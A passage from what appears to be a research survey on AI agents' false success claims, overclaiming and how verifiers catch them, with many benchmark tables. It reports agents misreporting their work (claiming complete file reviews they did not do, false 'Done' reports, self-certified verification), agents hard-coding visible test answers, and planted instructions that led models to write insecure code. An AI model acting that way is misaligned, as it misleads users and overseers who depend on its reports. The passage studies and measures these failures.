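| 2 | The agent requests a transfer with the wrong name, and the service accepts the call | In progress |
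| 3 | The agent claims that the file has arrived | Claim ready |
| 4 | The verifier keeps reading the second site until the deadline | Verification pending |
| 5 | The file never appears, so the software withholds acceptance | Blocked |
| 6 | The software restarts the agent with the correct identifier and a new deadline | Recovered |
| 7 | The agent requests the transfer again and submits a new claim | Verification pending |
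| 8 | The verifier finds the right number of bytes at the second site | Verified |

The missed deadline stays on record even though the second attempt succeeded. If the agent had requested the right transfer but the service had been slow, the software would have waited instead of restarting the agent. The software allows at most three rounds of recovery before it ends the task as unverified.

Orzechowski and colleagues tested their system on 112 transfers, half of them with an artificial delay that made the first deadline impossible to meet. It accepted 109 and ended three as unverified, and later readings contradicted none of the 109. Those readings used the same requirement, however, so a corrupted file of the correct length would have passed. The system added between 5% and 17% to the model bill for the two models whose costs the researchers measured.

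Nguyen and Tran's figures are less useful for judging whether their life cycle works. Their verifier approved 1,791 of 1,800 claims, but almost 98% of the records came from a single reporting source and only 17 came from production use. Nguyen and Tran don't know how many of the approved tasks had succeeded.

A verified result can also become outdated before anyone announces it. *Math Foundation Formalization Agent* handles this by discarding the last compiler result whenever the agent edits the proof. *ADF-EA* (2026) gives a more general rule, which allows a completion claim at time t only if

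(every goal g in G is covered by Pₜ) ∧ Uₜ = ∅ ∧ TerminalPolicyOK(Sₜ).

G is the set of goals, Pₜ the evidence that is still valid, and Uₜ the set of unresolved obligations. The last condition, which depends on the system's state Sₜ, requires that no unfinished action could still undo the result. For example, if another agent deleted the copied file after the check, the evidence that it had arrived would no longer be valid once the software detected the change, and the software would have to withhold the claim.

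## How often agents report success falsely

Many systems end a task when an agent claims to have completed it, so it matters how often such claims are wrong. A false success is a claim of success that the environment contradicts. It should be counted separately from *overclaiming*, which is reporting work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. An agent that opens 60 files and reports reading 100 is overclaiming, even if its conclusions are right. If an agent takes every step it lists but wrongly concludes that the result is correct, it reports a false success without overclaiming.

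### False success in customer service

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer versions have since replaced. Of these runs, 1,730 failed, meaning that the final state of the environment did not match what the task required.

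Software labelled each failed run by searching the agent's closing message for set phrases. "Successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an admission of failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, were labelled ambiguous. A person checked 200 of the unambiguous labels and agreed with 91.5% of them. The search doesn't identify which action a message refers to, so if an agent truthfully reported a refund but the run failed for another reason, the software could count the run as a false success.

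| Domain | Runs | Failures | Failures with a success claim | Failures admitted | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The 45% for the airline tasks is the share of failed runs in which the agents claimed success, not the share of their claims that were false. Someone reading a claim doesn't yet know whether the run failed, so they need to know what share of claims are right. The agents made false claims in about 177 of the 393 failed runs. The other 1,404 runs succeeded. If the agents also claimed success in all of those, 89% of their roughly 1,581 claims were right. The same calculation gives 88% for retail and 99.6% for telecom.

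However, agents that succeed don't always say so. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents control a robot and must state whether they succeeded, they claimed success in 120 of 126 successful attempts. But *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which also studied agents in physical settings, found that one model did not report success in 201 of the 399 episodes in which it reached the goal. If agents had claimed success in only half of the successful airline runs, 80% of their success claims would have been correct instead of 89%.

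The low telecom figure may reflect the customer's role. In that domain, the simulated customer can also check the state of the service, so an agent that wrongly announces a repair may hear that the fault is still there. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since only one domain worked this way, it produced just 15 false successes, and its tasks differed from the others in other ways. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* reports results for 114 telecom tasks without a simulated customer. The agent ended the run itself and scored zero on 63 tasks with GPT-4.1 and 30 with GPT-5.5. In one of these runs, the connection speed was 27.5 megabits per second, but the task required at least 200. An agent can end a run without meaning that it succeeded, however, so these results don't settle whether the customer's role explains the low figure.

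### AppWorld and the runs that reported nothing

Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments. Its agents record "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. In 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status (75.8%), the agent claimed success. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all long out of date.

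The 75.8% also leaves out 1,042 runs, across the two agent designs analysed, in which the agent stopped without recording a status. If all of those runs failed, the agents claimed success in 49% of their failures, which is close to the airline figure. But 71% of the 2,014 successes they recorded were false, so their claims were far less reliable than those of the airline agents.

### Spotting a false success from the log

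A common safeguard is to have another language model read the log of a run and judge whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on the customer-service runs and compared them by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones.

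The best judge reached 0.64, so it would put such a pair in the wrong order more than a third of the time. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help. A simple classifier trained on the words and short phrases in labelled runs reached about 0.83 on unseen tasks. If people reviewed the 10% of runs rated most suspicious, the classifier's selection would include 72% of the false successes and the best judge's 13%. Half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms.

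This comparison favours the classifier, because it had trained on runs from the same benchmark and the judges had not. When the classifier learned from airline runs and then rated retail runs, or the reverse, its score fell to just under 0.7. The judges were also older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they could not query the database. They tended to rate a failed run as more complete if the agent claimed success than if it admitted failure.

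On AppWorld, the judges saw only the agents' tool calls and had to tell false successes from admitted failures. The best judge scored 0.54, compared with 0.95 for the classifier.

### Overclaiming in file reviews

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test in which twelve models reviewed sets of files and wrote one-page briefs. The five tasks included a security audit of 100 code files and a planning brief based on 519 documents. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, giving 1,140 runs in total.

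Software counted a file as opened if at least one line found only in that file had entered the agent's context. The files in each task were small enough to fit in the context together. A language model then compared the agent's final message and report with the list of opened files. The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each set of files.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
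|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and said so | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. Smyth and colleagues call 80.4% of these incomplete runs misleading because the agent either made a false claim (overclaimed) or didn't mention the gap. Agents overclaimed in 52.8% of the incomplete runs. The choice of measure affects how models compare. Grok 4.6 overclaimed in 10% of its incomplete runs and left the gap unmentioned in 66%. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 74% and 2%.

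Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the relevant lines had entered their context and 1.8% when some or all of the lines had not, so the false claim itself didn't cause the misses. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects than those that made the false claim, but they had warned the reader. Agents that truthfully claimed to have opened every file still missed about a third of the defects.

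Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, so these rates don't describe ordinary reviews.

In a further 1,200 runs with three Claude and three GPT models, the agent either had to use subagents or was not allowed to. Each column of the table covers 600 runs.

| Result | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
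| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews that were misleading | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |
| Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |

Requiring agents to use subagents cut misleading reports from 46% of all runs to about 31%, because more reviews were complete. But when files remained unread, the Claude models became less likely to admit it. The GPT models were misleading in more than 90% of incomplete reviews with or without subagents.

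### Reports that developers challenged

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected conversations from real software projects in which a developer challenged a coding agent's claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. Of 339 such claims, 235 overstated the task's success. Two of these belong to more than one group in the table.

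| How the claim overstated success | Claims |
|---|---|
| The agent claimed that the work was complete, but a required part was missing | 110 |
| The agent promised behaviour under a condition that the code didn't handle | 71 |
| The agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked | 56 |

In one case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch to the project's main repository and reported "Done". But the developer's pull request, the proposal meant to receive the changes, tracked a branch in another copy of the repository. This was a false success but not overclaiming, because the agent had done the merging, testing and pushing. Another agent overclaimed when it listed a chart button among seven places where it had added a tooltip, although it had added only supporting code there.

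The 235 claims make up 69% of the collection, which covers only errors that developers noticed and agents admitted. To estimate how common errors are, Yang and colleagues examined a separate random sample of 435 reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). These claims include wrong counts and mistaken technical explanations, so the share of reports with a false claim of success could be much lower.

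The researchers also had GPT-6 Astra look for the wrong claims by comparing each report with the log of the work. When asked only to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them. With instructions based on the error types from the first collection, it caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. It did much better than Advani's judges, although checking individual claims is a different task from rating a whole run.

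### Failed tasks that agents certified as verified

Some agents also report that they have checked their work. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the failures of one model, Kimi K3, in a harness called openJiuwen. The model failed 45 of the 63 command-line tasks it attempted from Terminal-Bench 4. Ten of the failed runs ended without a final report, and in the other 35 the agent reported that it had verified every requirement.

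In one task, the agent had to design a games console whose video output matched a reference image exactly. Its repairs removed most of the errors. It then ran a check that wrongly compared frame 60 from its own simulation with frame 40 from the console. The agent found no difference and reported a pixel-perfect match, but the grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong.

In three other failures, the agent noticed a discrepancy and blamed something other than its work, such as a fault in its test. The grader later failed the same items. These results come from a single attempt at each task with one combination of model and harness. The harness prompts agents to recheck every requirement before finishing, which may have encouraged them to report that they had done so.

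### Admissions of failure and reports during the work

Agents' admissions of failure are usually reliable. In the AppWorld data, all 454 runs that recorded a failure had failed. In *CodeActionBench*, 40 of 42 failure claims were right. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, compared their final reports with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion.

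Reports made during a task follow a different pattern. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* added a rule to tau2-bench's telecom tasks that the agent must end every message to the customer with a tag naming the current stage. The stages were gathering information, ready to act, partway through its changes, and finished. Software compared each tag with the actual state. The table shows the percentage of correct tags for four successive OpenAI models.

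| Model | Before acting | Partway through | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

The figures for the last two models ignore a formatting error that made many of their tags unreadable to the software.

Premature claims of success were a minority of the errors partway through tasks. Among the five models that did worst at this stage, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags named an earlier stage and 10% to 18% claimed completion. GPT-6 Astra made no errors partway through, but it often described finished tasks as unfinished. It may have taken "completed" to mean that the customer's problem was solved. On tasks where the correct outcome was to hand the customer over to a human, it never used the "completed" tag after doing so.

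A scripted test with nine models is more relevant to teams. The researchers removed the tool that the agent needed for the remaining step and assigned that step to another system. The share of reporting points at which agents claimed completion too early rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The agent had arguably finished its own part, but the task was still incomplete. A lead agent that thought such a report covered the whole task would stop too soon.

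### Why the figures differ so widely

How often agents succeed has a large effect on how far their claims can be trusted. Let s be the share of tasks that succeed, c the share of successes that carry a success claim, and q the share of failures that carry one. The share of success claims that are wrong is then

(1 − s)q / ((1 − s)q + sc).

The table applies this to the studies that measured whether the task succeeded, including Orzechowski and colleagues' test of file transfers. The customer-service and Terminal-Bench rows rest on the assumption that agents claimed success whenever they succeeded. The AppWorld row rests on the assumption that every run without a recorded status failed.

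| Tasks | Tasks that succeeded | Failures with a success claim | Success claims that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom service | 89% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Airline service | 78% | 45% | 11% |
| Retail service | 78% | 47% | 12% |
| Robot control, most successful agent | 73% | 15% | 5% |
| File transfers | 59% | 91% | 47% |
| Robot control, least successful agent | 45% | 27% | 27% |
| Terminal-Bench 4, Kimi K3 | 29% | 78% | 66% |
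| AppWorld | 17% | 49% | 71% |

The airline and AppWorld agents claimed success in similar shares of their failures, 45% and 49%. But the airline agents succeeded in 78% of tasks and the AppWorld agents in only 17%, so 11% of the airline agents' claims of success were wrong, compared with 71% in AppWorld. A team's claims will therefore probably become less reliable when it is given harder work, even if its agents are no more likely to claim success when they fail.

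Failed agents' tendency to claim success can change with task difficulty. Among AppWorld failures with a recorded status, the share that claimed success fell from 88% on the easiest tasks to 70% on the hardest. A fall of that size would only partly offset the effect of a much lower success rate.

OverclaimBench and the work-report study don't fit in the table because they compared reports with the agents' records instead of measuring whether whole tasks succeeded. Their main figures also measure different things. The 80.4% is a share of incomplete reviews and includes those where the agent stayed silent, while the 37% is a share of all reports and includes errors unrelated to success.

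Researchers can also raise the rate of false success reports by making tasks harder. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) did this by interfering with websites while agents used them. Four of the six agents that read pages as text ended almost every run by signalling completion, but 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged message that the request had succeeded, and declared the task finished without checking the order's status.

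## Why an agent is a weak judge of its own work

Agents usually check their work before they report success. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that ten agents working on command-line tasks checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of runs, but that these checks detected only 61% of the wrong solutions.

An agent may misjudge its own work for several reasons. It may repeat the misunderstanding that caused a mistake, judge work it has just produced too leniently, or not know the test that the work has to pass. Its training may have rewarded it for appearing to succeed, or it may have lost the record of what it did. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same mistake, and the evidence for the first three is much stronger than for the last two.

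### Repeating the same misunderstanding

An agent that misreads a request may write the wrong code and then check it against the same misreading. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of shared error in questions about medical images, such as which side of the body a finding is on. Six small open models answered the questions, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh context. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

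A lenient judge might accept wrong answers no matter who wrote them. The researchers therefore also had all six models judge each other's wrong answers, without telling them who wrote them. They then adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each author's errors were. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own. A model that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

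Models might also favour their own answers, right or wrong. To separate this bias from leniency towards errors, Jin and colleagues compared equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| Kind of answer | How much more often models accepted their own answers than others' |
|---|---|
| Right | 10.5 percentage points |
| Wrong | 17.6 percentage points |

A model's general liking for its own work could explain a gap of about 10 points, but not the extra 7 points of leniency towards wrong answers. This extra leniency was statistically significant only on average across the models, and no single model's result was significant after correction for multiple tests. It was 26 points for Gemma-4 and close to zero or negative for three others.

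When the models solved the problem again without seeing their earlier answer, they gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one in 79% of cases, which suggests that seeing the earlier answer was not the only thing that swayed them. A procedure called MirageCheck worked better by asking a narrower question. The model identifies a visible difference between its answer and a rival answer, then looks for that difference in the image with both answers hidden. This cut the share of wrong answers accepted to 39.5%. The model was still a weak judge, and its average accuracy on right and wrong answers was 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

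The 71% figure is probably a poor guide to other work. Across five models, the rate of accepting wrong answers was 22 to 34 percentage points higher for medical images than for general ones.

Something similar happens when models test their own code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, gave five models faulty programs they had written earlier. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a fresh session from the task description alone caught 25%. The same model wrote the tests in both cases, so seeing the faulty code made the tests worse. The fresh tests still missed three-quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers had excluded the easiest ones.

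Much of this error seems to be specific to each model. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that when three leading models judged the same work, their mistakes overlapped by only 16% to 21%. This is one argument for having a different model check an agent's work.

### Leniency towards work just produced

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model rates an action more favourably because the model has just taken that action itself. In one condition, the model saw the action in a user's message in a new conversation. In the others, it rated the action in the same response that produced it or in its next response.

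| Where GPT-5 rated its own code changes | Chance of rating a working change above a faulty one |
|---|---|
| New conversation | 99% |
| Next response | 92% |
| Same response | 89% |

The model's ratings rose more for faulty code than for working code, which made the two kinds of code harder to tell apart. In another test, the researchers planted instructions in a project's files that led models to write insecure code. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such code if they had just written it. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of forwarding a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when it had just forwarded the document itself.

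A repeated misunderstanding can't explain these differences, because the same model judged the same action in each case. Simply telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect, and letting it reason more didn't consistently help. The bias was usually much weaker when another model had produced the action. Moving the work to a new context is therefore an easy way to reduce this kind of leniency. It would not have helped with the medical images, where the models already judged their answers in fresh contexts. The experiments used short exchanges, so the size of the effect in long agent runs is unknown.

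Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no such leniency in a different task. Four mid-range models wrote texts that had to follow simple rules, such as using only capital letters. When a draft broke a rule, the researchers found a small edit that fixed it and checked the result with an ordinary program. They then asked the model that had written the draft, in its original conversation, whether to accept the edit. They also asked a different model the same question in a new conversation.

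The results don't show that models defended their own work, which would have led them to reject more of these valid edits. Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the edits and the other models rejected 20.4%, a difference of −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). In 38 of their 39 rejections, the models that wrote the drafts said that the edit was inadequate or broke something else, rather than that they preferred their original.

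This is good evidence against a strong, general bias in models toward their own text, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. The models also differed in how strictly they judged other models' drafts, which makes the comparison less reliable. More importantly, the task was easier than the one an agent faces at the end of its work, because someone had already found the fault and written the correction. Both results can be true if models overlook faults in what they have just produced but accept a specific correction.

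### Not having the real test

An agent that doesn't have the acceptance test must write its own, and that test may leave out the same requirements that its work does. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system that writes code and tests together and revises both. In most of the system's failures, the final code passed the system's tests but failed the project's.

*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add features in stages, shows that an agent's own passing test can be weak evidence that its code works. Of the stages that ended with a passing self-written test, 52.7% passed the hidden tests. Some of the failures may have come from harder stages, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same stage. Attempts that ended with a passing self-written test succeeded 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those that ended with a failing one.

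An agent checking its own work may struggle mainly with deciding what the right result is. *Coding Triangle* (2025) found that models scored up to 40% higher on tests they wrote themselves than on the real tests. When a correct program supplied the expected outputs for inputs the model had generated, their scores were at most 5% higher. The two sets of inputs also differed, so the expected outputs may not explain the whole difference.

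In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) studied ten current coding agents that received written requests but not the tests used to grade their code. The agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of an undetected mistake. When the same ten models reviewed finished code, they judged it correctly only 53% of the time. They were far less accurate than GPT-5 was in the authorship experiment, probably because each faulty program here was one that an agent had submitted as finished, paired with a working program for the same request.

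An agent may also know its goal but be unable to measure it. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a website to increase signups. A separate program, which the agent could not access, simulated visitors and calculated signups from features such as page size and the number of steps. Each run had six cycles, and after each cycle one of three judges decided whether to keep the agent's change. The website started with 33 signups, and the figures below are averages of three runs.

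| Who decided | Accepted changes that did not help | Most signups reached | Signups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, by its own report | 56% | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger model that read the pages and changes | 44% | 100 | 87 |
| The simulation | 0%, by design | 113 | 113 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, so relying on its report meant accepting every change. In one run, its first three changes raised signups from 33 to 104. It then added praise from customers, an email field and a named testimonial. Each change sounded sensible but reduced signups, which ended at 91. The stronger model was more critical, but it also rejected 37.5% of the changes that helped.

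Park and Choi then gave the agent a different goal, a list of five requirements that anyone could check by reading the pages. The stronger model no longer accepted any unhelpful changes. The model itself was the same, so the improvement came from having the success criterion in front of it. The agent still called every change an improvement, though half of them achieved nothing. The tests were small pilots, and the researchers chose how the simulated visitors would respond, so the percentages don't carry over to real websites.

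In the file-transfer experiment by Orzechowski and colleagues, agents reported most failed transfers as complete even when they had the exact target and deadline, so a missing criterion can't fully explain why agents misjudge their own work.

### Rewards for appearing to succeed

Developers often train agents by scoring their attempts and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a confident final message or passing a weak test is enough for a high score, training could teach an agent to claim success regardless of the result. This is a plausible explanation for false claims of completion, but it remains a conjecture. Researchers could test it directly by training two copies of a model, rewarding one for work that looks complete and the other for work that a reliable check confirms, and then comparing how often each falsely claims success. If both did so equally often, incentives would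 be a poor explanation.

The evidence that training can improve self-checking is better. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after explicit practice. Luo and colleagues let a model produce a complete solution, had a stronger model check and repair it, and trained the first model on the checking and repair. This raised the success rates of three Qwen models by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points. Slightly more than half of the average gain came after the first complete solution. These improvements don't show that earlier training rewarded false claims, because a model could also be bad at checking if it had never practised.

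An agent's incentives can also come from its instructions. Park and Choi describe an agent that spent six weeks trying to grow a web service. Its rules counted a cycle as successful if it produced a new analysis. The agent accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while measures such as signups and payments stayed at zero or did not grow. After a separate program began to require real-world results, the agent started releasing changes instead of writing analyses. This was a single case without a comparison, and the model's training did not change.

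### Losing the record of the work

When a long run no longer fits in the context, the harness may replace older text with a summary. If the summary includes the fact that tests passed but not which tests, the agent may wrongly assume that everything was tested. Nobody seems to have measured how often this leads to false reports of success, and Khullar and colleagues did not study shortened histories. Park and Choi recommend keeping progress in files that the agent can only add to, because repeated summaries lose and distort information, but they did not test this advice separately.

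The coding benchmarks offer indirect evidence. Cuadron and Gupta started a new conversation for each of 20 successive requests on the same project, and the agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that had begun to fail. In *FeatureArc*, Claude Opus 5.5 spent 15.0% of its tool calls on testing after a failed stage and 15.3% after a successful one, which suggests it hadn't noticed the failure. But an agent with a complete history might have overlooked the same mistakes. To isolate the effect of lost context, researchers would need to compare agents that differ only in how much of their history they keep.

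Agents can also make false reports without losing context. In the file-review study by Smyth and colleagues, all the files in a task fitted into the context together, yet agents still claimed to have done complete reviews when they had not. Keeping the full history can even make an agent's judgement more lenient, since the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured depends on the work being in the agent's own conversation. An agent could avoid both lost context and this leniency by starting its check in a new context with access to a saved log of commands and results.

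### When self-checking helps

Some work is much easier to check than to produce. Solving an equation may take many steps, while checking a solution may only require substituting it back in. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) cites formal mathematics, where a program can check every step of a proof, and systems that keep a model's code only if it does well in an automatic test. An agent can safely start such a check itself, because its opinion doesn't affect the result. But the check covers only what someone has specified, so a valid proof can still prove a different statement from the one the user wanted.

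Running a real test also helps with ordinary work, as long as the agent reads the output and acts on it. In the study by Luo and colleagues, success rates rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. The solution was wrong 93% of the time when a check reported an error, but right only 52% of the time when the check found none.

An example shows why a failed check is so much more informative than a passed one. Suppose 30 of 100 first solutions are right. Using detection rates close to those in the study gives these results:

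| First solution | Check finds an error | Check finds no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Wrong | 43 | 27 | 70 |

The check finds an error in 46 solutions, and 43 of those are wrong, so the agent has good reason to revise them. But half of the 54 solutions that pass are also wrong. As with completion claims, a pass would be more reliable if more of the solutions were right to begin with.

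Tests work best when failures are obvious. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced faults into agents' tools. The agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

Agents also check their work better if they write down how an action could be wrong before testing it. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent called BlackSwan that does this, and it refused to end the task in 20.7% of failed runs and 2.9% of successful ones. An otherwise similar agent that looked for confirmation refused in 1.8% of failed runs and 4.1% of successful ones. Even BlackSwan let most failed runs end. The most common error was leaving out a required change, which is hard to catch by checking proposed actions because the agent never proposes the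 missing one.

Self-checking does not justify letting an agent certify its own work. It removes many of the errors the agent can detect, so those that remain are often ones its checks miss. Repeating the same checks would add little, and the agent would report success just as confidently.

Cuadron and Gupta measured how much a small amount of outside information helps. Whenever an agent's work on a request failed the hidden tests, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work. The share of projects that passed all the tests at the end rose from 51% to 59%. Starting again without the message did not help. The agents could therefore repair some mistakes they had not found themselves, but only after learning that their work had failed an outside check.

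## Independent checks, and how they fail

The coding agents that Cuadron and Gupta studied repaired some of their mistakes once they learned that an outside check had failed. How far a team can rely on such a check depends partly on how independent the verifier is of the worker. Three questions help to judge this:

- Does the verifier make the same errors as the worker?
- Does it rely on evidence that the worker selected or wrote?
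- Does it gain anything if the work passes?

Suppose an agent reports that it has moved 200 customer records to a new database. If a copy of the same model checks the work, it may misread the request in the same way as the agent. A different model that reads only the agent's report sees only the evidence the agent chose to include. A lead agent could query the database itself, but if its instructions reward it for finishing jobs quickly, it has a reason to accept the report. A short program that counts the rows avoids all three problems, but even this independent check would pass 200 rows with the wrong contents.

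| Check | What it takes in | What it returns | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable test | A program, with inputs and expected outputs | Pass or fail | No test covers one of the requirements |
| Query of the environment | The live state, such as a database | The actual value | The state is right, but the agent broke a rule or misreported its work |
| Criteria fixed in advance | The request, before work starts | Conditions for the result | The criteria misread the request |
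| Proof checker | A formal statement and its proof | Valid or invalid | The statement isn't what the user meant |
| Second model | The task and the answer | An opinion | It makes the worker's mistake too |
| Evidence-gathering agent | The log and access to the environment | A verdict with evidence | It defers to somebody else's opinion |
| Claim records | Each claim and the record of the action behind it | Supported, contradicted or undecidable | The worker left an action out of the record |
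| Human review of a sample | Some of the accepted work | An estimate of the error rate | Rare faults fall outside the sample |

### How much a pass is worth

Let p be the share of attempts that are right, s the share of right work that the verifier passes, and f the share of wrong work that it passes. Accepted work is then right with probability

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The table uses p = 0.2 and s = 0.95, so the agent usually fails and each verifier rarely rejects good work.

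| Verifiers | Accepted work that is right |
|---|---|
| One, with f = 0.4 | 37% |
| One, with f = 0.1 | 70% |
| Two with f = 0.1 that always agree | 70% |
| Two with f = 0.1, where the second passes half of the wrong work that the first passed | 82% |
| Two with f = 0.1 and independent errors | 96% |

A second verifier is worth much more if it makes different mistakes from the first. But two verifiers with independent errors also reject about 10% of correct work, compared with 5% for one.

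Retrying until something passes does not raise these figures when attempts are independent. With f = 0.1, the verifier accepts 27% of attempts, so the agent needs 3.7 attempts on average, and the attempt that passes still has a 70% chance of being right. Retrying can lower the share of accepted work that is right if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the agent has a 40% chance of solving half of its tasks on each attempt and can never solve the rest. With one attempt per task, 70% of accepted work is right, as before. If the agent retries every task until it passes, the verifier eventually accepts a wrong answer for every unsolvable task, and only 43% of accepted work is right. Limiting retries reduces this effect.

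Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define *verifier gain* as the share of accepted work that is right minus the share of all attempts that are right. In the example with f = 0.1, the gain is 50 percentage points. They tested the measure on 144 pairs of models, in which one model solved problems and the other checked the answers. As expected, it predicted the real improvement better with ten attempts allowed than with three, because it describes unlimited retries.

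### Tests, queries and proof checkers

A test's result doesn't depend on the worker's report, but a test covers only the requirements that its author thought of. *SpecBench* (2026) measures what visible tests miss in long coding tasks by comparing agents' results on tests of individual features, which they can see while they work, with their results on hidden tests. Some agents built features that passed alone but did not share data with each other, so the whole program failed. Others stored the expected answers to the visible tests in a table instead of writing the program. The gap between visible and hidden test results was larger for weaker models.

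Many tasks require changing something in the world rather than writing a program. A verifier can check these by reading the state directly, as in the file-transfer study by Orzechowski and colleagues, but someone still has to decide which values to check.

Ding and colleagues rank the signals that research agents use to check their results. Proof checkers come at the top, followed by executable tests and physical experiments, while human judgement and a model's opinion are near the bottom. The ranking reflects how far a verdict can be trusted, but even a trustworthy verdict may cover only part of the task. For example, an agent asked for a program that sorts a list might prove that the program's output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that condition, so the proof checker would be right to accept the proof. The agent also needs to prove that the output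 contains the same items as the input. Experiments have a similar weakness because they depend on the measurement. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported dozens of new compounds and was later criticised for how it had identified them.

### Criteria fixed before the work starts

A verifier that writes its criteria after seeing the result may adjust them to fit. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid this with a system called VeriMAP, in which the planner writes the checks along with the plan:

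1. The planner divides the task into subtasks and names the inputs and outputs of each.
2. For each subtask, it writes checks, either as short Python programs or as instructions for a model.
3. A worker that sees only its own subtask and the outputs it needs produces a result.
4. The verifier runs every check, and the subtask fails if any check fails.
5. The worker gets the reasons for the failure and can try again, up to three attempts in all.
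6. If the subtask still fails, the planner writes a new plan, and the work starts again. There can be up to five rounds of planning.

In one example, the agents had to find a number x that never solves the equation (1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0, whatever the value of a. They rearranged it to

a = −(x⁴ + x³ − 2x²) / (x⁴ − 3x² − 4)

and looked for values of x that make the denominator zero, which gave 2 and −2. A generic verifier accepted both. The planner's check instead put each candidate back into the original equation. With x = 2 the equation becomes 16 = 0, which is never true, but with x = −2 it becomes 0 = 0, which is always true. The check rejected −2, and the worker then gave the correct answer, 2.

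The table compares VeriMAP with a single strong agent and with a similar team whose verifier judged the work only against the subtask's instructions. GPT-4.1 was the single agent and both teams' planner, while the much smaller GPT-4o-mini carried out the subtasks.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Team with a generic verifier | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
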